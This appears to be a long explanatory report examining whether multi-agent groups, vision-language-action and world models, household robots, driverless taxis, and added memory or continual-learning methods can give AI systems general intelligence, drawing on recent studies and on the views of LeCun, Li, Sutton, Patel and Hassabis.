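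Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because they can study news, company filings and operations at the same time. Crafting in Minecraft is harder to divide because each action depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The groups with a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. These groups used much of their budget on messages, although the job needed only three actions.

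That budget was small, averaging about 4,800 tokens per trial, or a few thousand words. A group had to divide it among its members, so each had fewer tokens to reason with than a single agent did. This is a fair test of whether organisation alone helps, but a company with a valuable problem can pay for more computation. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a large group would perform if every member had as much computation as a single agent.

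Kim and colleagues also found that groups usually stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The rule is rough, and the debating groups' small gain on office tasks is an exception. The models they used are now over a year old. If the rule still holds, better models will make groups unnecessary for many of today's tasks, and groups will be most useful for problems still too hard for one agent.

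In the study, independent groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, debating groups by 7.8 and groups with a coordinator by 4.4. These factors are estimates of the extra work that failures of coordination caused, based on the text the agents produced, rather than counts of wrong answers. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The factors also did not help to predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the groups.

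Independent groups did badly here, although separate calls worked so well on the Tower of Hanoi. The main difference is probably that nothing in these groups compared the answers. More agents produced more errors, and the software included those errors in the final answer.

### How groups fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of groups of agents built with seven popular frameworks. The groups failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. The study identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The first category covers failures that came from the system's design, such as agents ignoring the task description or repeating steps. The second covers failures between agents, such as one ignoring another's information or guessing instead of asking. In the third, the group stopped too early or accepted a wrong result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same categories,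 reports that about a third of failures arose between agents.

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not remove all these failures, just as a badly organised company can fail with excellent staff. One of their changes to a group's workflow raised its success by 9.4%, a useful gain but far from a complete fix.

The later paper *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs and attributed them less to first mistakes than to failures to repair mistakes, check work and reach agreement. Problems with a moderator or hierarchy appeared in 43% of the failures, so a coordinator can introduce problems of its own. Contributions with little useful content were more than three times as common in failed runs with seven agents as elsewhere.

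Discussion can also lead agents to give up a right answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which criticism from other agents led a group to abandon a correct minority view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones forecast confidently without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but people in committees make the same mistakes.

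Larger groups have more to coordinate. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents, and their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns of work for a group of ten, compared with seven for one agent. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in groups of seven, while a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best in smaller groups when its agents debated. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of groups that build applications, each agent used the fewest tokens when the group had about eight, though token use doesn't measure how good the applications were. OpenAI had trouble getting thousands of agents to divide up mathematical work, which fits this pattern.

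### Why copies make the same mistakes

The voting formula assumes independent errors, but the errors of a model's copies are far from independent. The copies have the same weights, so any falsehood the model learned from its training data is in all of them. Randomness in choosing words makes their answers vary but doesn't give them new information.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. If it has a 10% chance of error on every question, sampling answers until one leads by three votes raises its accuracy to 99.9%. If it is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the rest, a thousand copies will still score 90%. METR's data look more like the second case than they would if runs were independent. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

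Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated. One likely reason is that companies train their models on much of the same text.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, since the test was multiple choice, but the group had more knowledge than a vote could extract. A coordinator that could tell which model was right on each question could have beaten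 every member, but it would have needed a good understanding of Colombian law or a reliable way to look it up.

Specialists should help most when they differ in ways that matter to the task, such as having access to different documents or training in different fields, but there is little direct evidence on this. Kim and colleagues tested mixed groups on web research, but the members differed mainly in general ability rather than in specialty. Mixed groups with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points below groups made up only of the stronger model, while mixed groups that debated gained about two points. The members' ability also seemed to matter more than the coordinator's, which mildly supports the idea that a modest coordinator could direct excellent specialists.

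### Could general intelligence arise from the group?

The patchwork hypothesis holds that general intelligence could arise from a network of agents that each lack it. It is clearly right in part, because groups can do things that their members cannot. GPT-4.1 mini could not make a million correct moves in one attempt, and groups completed far more of the financial analyses than single agents did. Human organisations also build aircraft that no employee could build alone.

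But the employees of an aircraft company are generally intelligent, so someone can notice if the plan does not fit the problem, even if that is not their job. In a network of narrow agents, something has to recognise an unfamiliar problem, divide it sensibly, find the right specialists and tell good answers from bad ones. In these experiments, people decided how to organise the groups, and in the Tower of Hanoi they also supplied the plan. Where agents had to divide the work themselves, they sometimes did it badly, as in Minecraft. Finding the right specialist may be hard too. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents with separate private information. It lists a kind of failure that Cemri and colleagues' categories do not cover, in which an agent has abilities that the rest of the team never discovers.

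A strong general model could do this organising. That would make the system more capable, but it would support the patchwork hypothesis less strongly, because much of the system's generality would be in that one model.

The experiments do not refute the hypothesis either. Kim and colleagues leave open whether much larger groups might develop specialised roles or hierarchies on their own, and none of the groups they tested consisted of real specialists. A better test would give a large network of narrow agents a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, without anyone dividing up the work in advance, and compare it with its best member on the same budget. If the network did better on nearly all the tasks, not just those that are easy to divide, such as a financial report, that would be good evidence that the generality came from the group.

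## Do vision, robotics and world models close the gap in the physical world?

A network of agents could include specialists in seeing and moving as well as in finance or law. Physical tasks are a hard test of the idea that added components can provide every ability that language models lack, because people have never written down most of what they know about handling objects. Developers have tried to supply this knowledge with pictures, recordings of robots, and models that predict what an action will do.

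### From a picture to a movement

A typical vision system cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the patches around it. A smaller network then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes the 196 vectors together with the user's question, then answers in text.

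A vision-language-action model produces movements instead. It learns from demonstrations, which people often record by steering a robot. As *LA4VLA* (2026) explains, each demonstration contains camera images, an instruction and the robot's actions, and the model learns to predict the actions from the other two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting commands as a special type of language. In one common design, developers divide each direction of movement into 256 steps and give each step its own token. If one command can move the gripper across a range of five centimetres, a step is about 0.2 millimetres. Other designs, including Physical Intelligence's π0, use a separate part of the network to produce smooth, continuous movements.

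A world model has a different job, which is to predict the results of actions.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language model | Images and text | Text |
| Vision-language-action model | Camera images and an instruction | The robot's next movements |
| World model | The present situation and a possible action | The situation that would follow |

A robot with a world model can compare possible actions before taking one. If the model predicts that pulling the bottom plate from a stack will bring the stack down, the robot can start with the top plate. A vision-language-action model may also start with the top plate, but only because its training made that movement likely.

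### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun developed the type of network that still recognises images in phone cameras and medical scans. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta after 12 years and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, which builds world models. He thinks language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. Mint reports that he thinks they mostly memorise and retrieve knowledge, and excel where language is itself the medium of reasoning, as in coding and mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore consistent with his view.

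He argues that text is a poor source of physical knowledge, and supports this with a calculation that Kiến Thức sets out. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens. At about three bytes each, that is 60 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and LeCun estimates that its eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. The total is

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes,

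which he rounds to 100. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI* (2026) gives a version with up to 30 trillion tokens, in which the text also comes to about 100 terabytes and would take a person several hundred thousand years to read. Either way, a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through its eyes as a large model has from text.

The comparison's weakness is that some bytes are far more informative than others. By LeCun's count, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for one minute takes in 120 megabytes, as much as about 200 novels, and nearly all of it is repetition. A short sentence, such as "glass breaks on stone but often survives on carpet", can replace many observations. Children born blind receive far less data, yet they learn that objects fall, break and block each other.

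Text leaves out a great deal about the physical world, such as how firmly to grip a wet plate. Developers can also train models on video, so a shortage of data can't be the whole problem. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but nobody claims that it understands the world as well as a four-year-old does. One likely reason is that a child also learns by dropping and pushing things and seeing what happens.

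LeCun also thinks that predicting tokens suits the physical world badly. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only around 100,000 of them, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model could predict a single frame instead, but when the future is uncertain, it tends to predict an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a ball hits a post and is equally likely to bounce one metre to the left or one metre to the right. Guessing either side gives an average squared error of (0² + 2²)/2 = 2, while guessing the middle gives an error of 1. Training therefore favours the middle, where the ball never goes. In a video, such averages look blurry.

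Engineers have found ways around this difficulty. Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future at random, and π0 does something similar for movements. LeCun's objection still applies to the amount of computation required, because a model that generates every pixel uses much of its computation on details that don't matter to any plan, such as leaves moving outside a window.

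His last argument is that planning needs a world model. A language model can write a plan that resembles plans in its training data without predicting what each step would do. The program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the maze game with guards is a partial counterexample, but that game had a grid and fixed rules, and a program that predicts how a crumpled bedsheet will move is much harder to write.

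### What LeCun and Li propose instead

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns what the camera sees now, x, into a vector, and does the same for what it sees a moment later, y. A predictor P receives the first vector and the action a that the robot took in between. Training reduces the difference between the predicted vector and the real one:

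‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖².

Because the model doesn't have to draw the next frame, the encoder can discard the leaves and keep the position of the cup. But it could also discard everything by turning every image into the same vector. The predictions would then always be correct, but they would contain no information about the scene. Designers prevent this by penalising vectors that vary too little from image to image, or by computing E(y) with a second copy of the encoder that changes slowly.

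To plan, the software also encodes a picture of the goal. It tries many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose final vector is closest to the goal's. The robot makes the first move, the camera takes a new picture, and the software plans again.

A team at Meta that included LeCun tested this with V-JEPA 2. After the million hours of video, the model learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is a good result for so little robot data, but people gave the system pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the goal, so it did not have to work out that it should grasp the object before moving it.

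Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, agrees with much of LeCun's diagnosis. She calls today's language models "wordsmiths in the dark", Mint reports, because they lack an understanding of the three-dimensional world. She argues for "large world models" that would provide spatial intelligence, the ability to reason about places and objects and interact with them. Her company, World Labs, builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes a user can explore.

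Li and LeCun disagree about what a world model should produce. Li wants it to generate a scene that stays consistent from every angle, while LeCun wants it to leave out details that aren't needed for planning. Li's approach seems better suited to designing a room or creating practice environments for robots, and LeCun's seems better suited to choosing the next movement quickly, but a combined system could use both.

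### Visual tests that people find easy

If LeCun and Li are right, models trained on enormous numbers of pictures should still make simple mistakes about space. They do, although the tests also show fast progress.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave models 388 visual questions of kinds that young children can solve, such as following a line through a tangle. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults, and in a smaller trial it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. No model scored above 20.5% at counting blocks in a three-dimensional pile, while people made no mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. In *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which uses picture problems from primary schools in Zambia and India, the best score was 78%, and models did worst on folding, reflection and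 rotation. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with six- and seven-year-olds and linked the children's advantage to Moravec's paradox, the observation that advanced reasoning is often easier for machines than the seeing and moving that small children do effortlessly.

These results are from January and February, and newer models have passed the best BabyVision score. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a harder test released in October, tests the ability to infer what a picture or video does not directly show. Its questions ask, for example, whether a car would fit between two parked cars, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Writers produced 3,466 tasks, and reviewers kept the 522 that needed no special knowledge and had an answer they all agreed on.

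Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, and Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6%. Astra's score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so it was not just guessing from the wording. Its weakest area was social understanding, at 46.1%. The human score is high partly because the reviewers threw out tasks on which people disagreed, so the test is a poor measure of how far ahead people are in vision generally. But this filtering does not explain why a model missed nearly half of a set of questions that people find obvious.

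The models' mistakes fit Li's diagnosis fairly well. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures across the models and attributed 53% to misreading what was visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, 41% to missing what the scene implied, and only 5% to errors of logic. More reasoning therefore had mixed effects. At one setting, it lowered Astra's score by 14 points on questions about what had happened before the moment pictured.

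The researchers also used 388 of the tasks to test whether a harness would help. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% in a harness that let it inspect the images more closely. The best combination, Astra with OpenAI's Codex, reached 59.3%. Across four pairs of model and harness, missed cues fell from 154 to 110, but the models mistook objects that overlapped in the picture for objects lined up in space almost as often as before (101 times, compared with 102).

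Zooming into a flat image cannot recover lost depth, as Guo and colleagues explain. But people saw the same flat images and answered 95% of the physical and spatial questions correctly. They could use a lifetime of experience with the sizes of cars and the way distant things look. The missing component might therefore be a specialist model that estimates depth, or better training of the language model itself, but not a better zoom tool.

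Better training has already helped a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% on the full test, and Astra scored 53.6% only a few months later. Treating the remaining 40 points as a permanent limit risks repeating the mistake that sceptics made about AutoGPT.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 the American company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes around San Francisco that had not been used in their training. The robots had to make a bed, fold towels and put them away, or collect toys in a basket. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company did not adapt the model, Helix 2.5, between homes. The robots had practised the same chores elsewhere, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, so the test covered new places and objects but not new tasks.

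The robots completed 237 of 420 trials (56%) in a blind evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Half-made beds earned no credit. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* (2026) gives success rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys. If the results were independent, the robots would complete all three chores about one time in six (0.67 × 0.62 × 0.40 ≈ 0.17).

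In the most informative comparison, Figure trained a second model on the same chore data but without first training it on Index, a collection of more than 16 million videos of people doing things, and it succeeded in only 9% of trials. Figure also found that results improved predictably with more of this video training, much as language models improve with more text. Nobody outside the company has checked these results. If they hold up, they support both LeCun's view that physical skill has to come from something other than text and the more optimistic view that enough of the right data will produce it.

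Results for other robot models are just as uneven. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5, a successor to π0, took meat off a grill in every trial but never placed cups on a holder, although it had trained on both tasks. It averaged 24% on tasks it had not trained on. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports the developer's claim that the newer π0.7 folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms after seeing folding only on much smaller arms. This is transfer between robot bodies, but of a skill the model already had. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says that customers who want to adapt its models to a new use still need data, computing power and further training.

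Products reflect these limits. The company 1X is taking orders for its home robot, NEO, at $20,000 for early buyers. According to Market Business News, NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote human expert for unfamiliar or complicated jobs. The robot maker Figure says general humanoid robotics has not been solved.

### Musk, LeCun and the driverless taxi

LeCun pointed to limits like these when he replied to Elon Musk after the Riemann proof, comparing self-driving cars with a 17-year-old learner and robots with an eight-year-old. Musk had not said which model he considered superintelligent or offered any specific evidence, according to El Cronista (2026). LeCun said cars had not reached level-5 autonomy, which means driving without human help in all conditions. He noted that developers had billions of hours of training data, and called the result "a rather strange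 kind of superintelligence".

NDTV quotes some of the replies. One person pointed out that the 17-year-old already had 17 years of training. Another wrote that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying paying passengers.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provides the best evidence for the second reply. By September its taxis were running without drivers in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). State data show about 1.5 million rides in California that month (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). The company's safety figures cover 271.3 million miles in five cities up to June. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is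 about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury collisions with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404.

These are Waymo's own numbers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioning that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so results from earlier miles may not represent current ones. Still, a difference this large would be hard to explain away entirely.

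Driverless cars are much weaker in the range of situations they can handle. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing the traffic. Nobody was hurt, but similar incidents had led to restrictions in May, and the company's corrections had not worked. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Its cars can also get help from remote staff when they run into trouble.

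LeCun was right that level 5 does not exist. His comparison with a 17-year-old is less fair, because a new driver cannot drive safely in all conditions either. Waymo appears to be much safer in the areas it serves than people with decades of practice. But a typical 17-year-old would understand at once what a closed road or a line of police cars meant. The taxis do best where they have the most experience, and they do worst when a driver has to interpret an unusual situation. The visual tests show a similar weakness.

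The taxis are also weak evidence for either side of the debate about language models. Waymo built a specialised system for one task, with its own sensors and maps. A language model can order a ride in one, as a person can, but that does not enable it to drive a forklift or carry a sofa downstairs.

### Does physical skill belong in the definition?

Paralysis doesn't make a person less intelligent, which is a good reason to leave bodily strength and dexterity out of a definition of general intelligence. If a robot drops a plate because its fingers have no sense of touch, the hardware is at fault, but many failures have other causes. NEO's remote experts use the robot's own body, so if they can do a job that its software cannot, the limitation is in the software. A useful rule would be to count a physical task as a test of intelligence when a person could do it by controlling the same machine.

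Part of the gap would remain even under a definition that excludes robots, because judging whether a car will fit into a space, or noticing who is in charge in a room, requires only looking and thinking. Astra's score on such questions counts against any claim that today's systems match people at all cognitive tasks. They could still surpass people at most paid desk work, which seldom requires judging physical spaces, though it often requires understanding other people.

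Suppose that in a few years a household robot does every chore as well as a person, using a language model to interpret requests and a world model to plan movements. Supporters of combined systems could say that an added component had supplied what was missing, as they predicted, while LeCun could say it was the component he had asked for. Such a pairing is clearly possible, since Meta's team has already connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos. Engineers could test which part contributed more by replacing the language model with a simple menu of chores and seeing how much worse the robot became. If it did nearly as well, the achievement would belong mainly to the world model, and calling the system a language model with additions would be misleading. If it could no longer cope with an unexpected request or situation, such as a guest asleep on the sofa, LeCun's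 claim that language models are a dead end would look wrong.

Test results could also show that LeCun is wrong, even without a robot. If a language model reached the human score on tests like Guo and colleagues' through ordinary multimodal training, with no separate world model, then predicting tokens would have been enough for much of the physical understanding that he says it cannot provide.

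## Can added memory replace learning from experience?

V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video but, like the language models people use every day, stopped learning when its training ended. A person who starts a new job keeps learning for years. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Developers currently use added memory, usually stored text, in its place. Unless memory works well enough as a substitute, the argument that combined systems will soon surpass people depends on someone finding a better way for them to learn.

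### Why a released model stops learning

Companies normally fix a model's weights before they release it, so praising or correcting a chatbot teaches it nothing lasting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that this protects the model. If every conversation changed it, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning users might gradually erase its earlier training. Fixed weights also mean customers get the model the company tested.

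According to the article, a chatbot that reads saved notes is like Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The tattoos can give him facts but not practice.

### What an employee learns in six months

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. They rewrote transcripts, picked clips to post and drafted essays with him, and Patel (2025) rated their work five out of ten. It bothered him more that they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things, such as what his audience liked, what excited him and which habits saved time. An editor has this knowledge after six months of work, but a model still has only what someone wrote down for it.

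Patel doubts that written notes can replace learning from experience. Suppose a saxophone teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes detailed instructions for the next student, who then tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched a saxophone. Nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became.

The analogy is a little unfair to language models, which are not beginners at writing or editing. Instructions are far more useful to an experienced saxophonist joining a new band than to a beginner. Patel's experience also shows that models can pick up a style. After he rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions, but it lost this understanding when the session ended. Session summaries preserved only part of it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work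 with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

Patel concluded in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 a model would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does. He added another argument in December, which the forum post *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces. AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, and Patel argued that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job. But a company might pay for the training because it wants a useful product now, whatever it expects in two years. Models that can learn on the job might also still benefit from training beforehand, as people do from school.

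### Sutton's case for starting again

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. An intelligent agent, in his view, has a goal, tries something, and finds out from the world whether it worked. A language model has no such standard of success for what it says in conversation. Sutton also argued that it doesn't really predict anything, because it doesn't change when the reply is unexpected.

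Patel objected that reinforcement learning gives models a goal, such as solving a mathematical problem, and that they often notice mistakes and try another approach. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a system can compute the consequences of an assumption, but has to learn the consequences of actions in the world by acting. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, which counts against the idea that these models cannot respond to surprise. But what it learned was in its context, and its weights stayed the same.

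Sutton thinks lasting learning is necessary because of his "big world hypothesis", which holds that no training set can cover every client, colleague and local habit an agent will meet. The agent therefore has to learn about its own part of the world while working there. Useful feedback may be rare. A person who starts a company might wait ten years to find out whether it succeeds. Reinforcement learning deals with such delays by learning to estimate the chance of eventual success. If taking a piece raises a chess program's estimate of its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the increase reinforces the move immediately.

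This is a strong case for learning from experience, but a weaker one against starting with a language model. Sutton admitted that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad. He objected because, historically, researchers who built in human knowledge became attached to it, and methods that relied on experience and computation overtook them. Patel later answered on the Dwarkesh Podcast that fossil fuels are not renewable either, yet civilisation did not reach a dead end by using them. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

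### What Hassabis thinks is missing

Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026). He agrees with Sutton about the gap but not about the starting point. Early in 2026 he repeatedly named the same few missing abilities:

- Continual learning. According to Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO on AI safety, agentic systems at India summit* (2026), he told a summit in New Delhi that today's models are "kind of frozen" and do not adapt to the situation they are in.
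- Memory that keeps what matters instead of storing everything.
- Reasoning and planning over long periods. People can plan over years, and models cannot.
- Consistency. A model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then get elementary mathematics wrong if someone words the question in a certain way. Researchers call such unevenness jaggedness.

Better memory might not fix all of this. In StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), a transcript of his April interview, Hassabis says that when he plays chess against Gemini, its reasoning sometimes identifies a move as a blunder and fails to find a better one, and Gemini then plays the blunder anyway. He says a precise reasoning system should not do this. Gemini already had the information it needed in its context, so storing more would not have helped.

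Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that large models like today's would certainly be a key component of AGI, but he leaned towards thinking that AGI would also need one or two more big innovations. By April he put the chance that it would need them at about 50%; otherwise, improvements to existing techniques would be enough. He still expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide.

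### Four ways to carry experience forward

Developers can keep a system's past experience in its context, in a searchable store, in notes it writes, or in its weights.

| Method | What it stores | How the model gets it back | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The full record of earlier work | The network processes the whole record | Computation, which grows with the record's length | The model overlooks the one line that matters |
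| Retrieval | Documents or past conversations | Software copies in the closest matches | A search for each request | The search misses a relevant item |
| The agent's own notes | Summaries and lessons | The harness adds them to the context | Some extra writing and reading | A note is wrong or leaves out the reason |
| Weight updates | Changes to the network | No lookup is necessary | Training and renewed testing | Old abilities get worse |

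Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in two million tokens, or about 25 novels, which is enough for most documents but not for a working life. Hassabis says that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, a 16-hour day would fill 48 million tokens, and a month about 1.4 billion. People manage with a working memory of about seven digits because the brain selects what to keep. Hassabis calls putting everything in the context window "duct tape", and he points out that even with a perfect record, the system would still have to search for what is relevant to the present decision.

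Retrieval handles much larger records, but it usually finds text that resembles the request, and a useful lesson may not resemble it. Suppose an agent is about to move a customer's delivery date. A search for delivery schedules may miss an important note that this customer once cancelled a contract over a surprise invoice, though an experienced account manager would think of it at once.

Notes that the agent writes can be more selective. A harness can prompt the agent to review each finished task and revise its standing instructions, so that it starts the next task with the lesson in its context. This works best when the lesson is easy to state, such as which test to run before changing a file. Notes can also preserve mistakes. If an agent wrongly concludes that a tool is broken, it may write this down, avoid the tool for months and never discover the error.

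A popular way to update weights cheaply is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of a model has a grid W of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all. Developers leave W alone and train two thin grids, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows. The layer then uses

W + BA

in place of W. B and A contain about 65,500 numbers between them, only 0.4% as many as W. Removing them restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which is a good way to adjust the recipes but a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

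### Why learning something new can erase something old

Larger changes risk catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys old abilities. This can happen even in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It is then trained only on a new example, to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). This changes only w₁, because w₂ has no effect when x₂ is 0. Once w₁ reaches 3, the network's answer for (1, 1) is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

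Training on the two examples together finds the weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which give the right answer to both. Developers therefore mix old material with the new, or retrain on everything. This is expensive because the model has to go over old material again to learn something new.

The brain seems to have a better method. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes more slowly. During sleep, the brain replays important episodes and works them into what it already knows. Hassabis, who studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, says that DeepMind borrowed this idea in 2013 for a program that learned Atari games partly by replaying its past successes. Replay is much harder for a language model, because it was trained on trillions of tokens and nobody knows in advance which abilities new training will damage.

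### Google's attempt to build learning in

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the design of transformers. A transformer's attention layers respond to every new token, but the layers that store long-term knowledge do not change after training. The paper compares this to a form of amnesia in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

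Their design, called Hope, has layers that update at several speeds. The fast layers soon lose what they learn, but a slower layer may still have it and can pass it back. Hope also includes a small network that changes how it updates itself as text arrives. It builds on an earlier Google design, Titans, in which a memory module alters its own weights when something surprising happens, which Sutton said language models do not do.

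In one experiment, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. A model with no extra memory layers could translate either language when it learned that language alone. When it learned one after the other, its translations became almost as bad as if it had seen neither. A version of Hope with three added levels of memory also learned them one after the other, and nearly matched the ordinary model's separate scores for each language. Versions of Meta's Llama models with the new layers also did better than earlier methods at learning new categories in stages, for example when sorting bank customers' questions into 77 topics.

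The results on other tests were more mixed.

| Test | Transformer | Hope |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight language and common-sense tests | 53.4% | 58.0% |
| Finding a passkey in 16,000 tokens | 79.8% | 100% |
| Finding the right item among several in 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | 14.8% |
| Recalling details from documents (FDA test) | 67.3% | 41.9% |

Hope is much worse when it has to recall exact details from a crowded text, as one would expect from a system that compresses its experience instead of keeping a full record. A second version, which kept ordinary attention and added the slower layers, scored 60.8% on the third test. So the two kinds of memory seem to complement each other, much as a doctor's years of practice complement the patient's file.

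These experiments are still far from matching six months of learning in a job. The largest models that the researchers built from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, and they trained them on 100 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the 20 trillion in LeCun's example of a typical large model. The tests of continual learning covered two languages or at most 150 categories of text, not thousands of loosely related lessons. In Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) wrote that the aim was to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper more cautiously states that the problem is not solved in general, and that a network of limited size has to forget some things to make room for others.

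### Would memory and frequent retraining be enough?

The model may not have to learn continuously. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton* that continual learning can be a property of a whole system. A company could update an agent's notes every day and retrain the model every month. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that just scaling such systems further will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but in April of that year Hassabis still called the problem unsolved.

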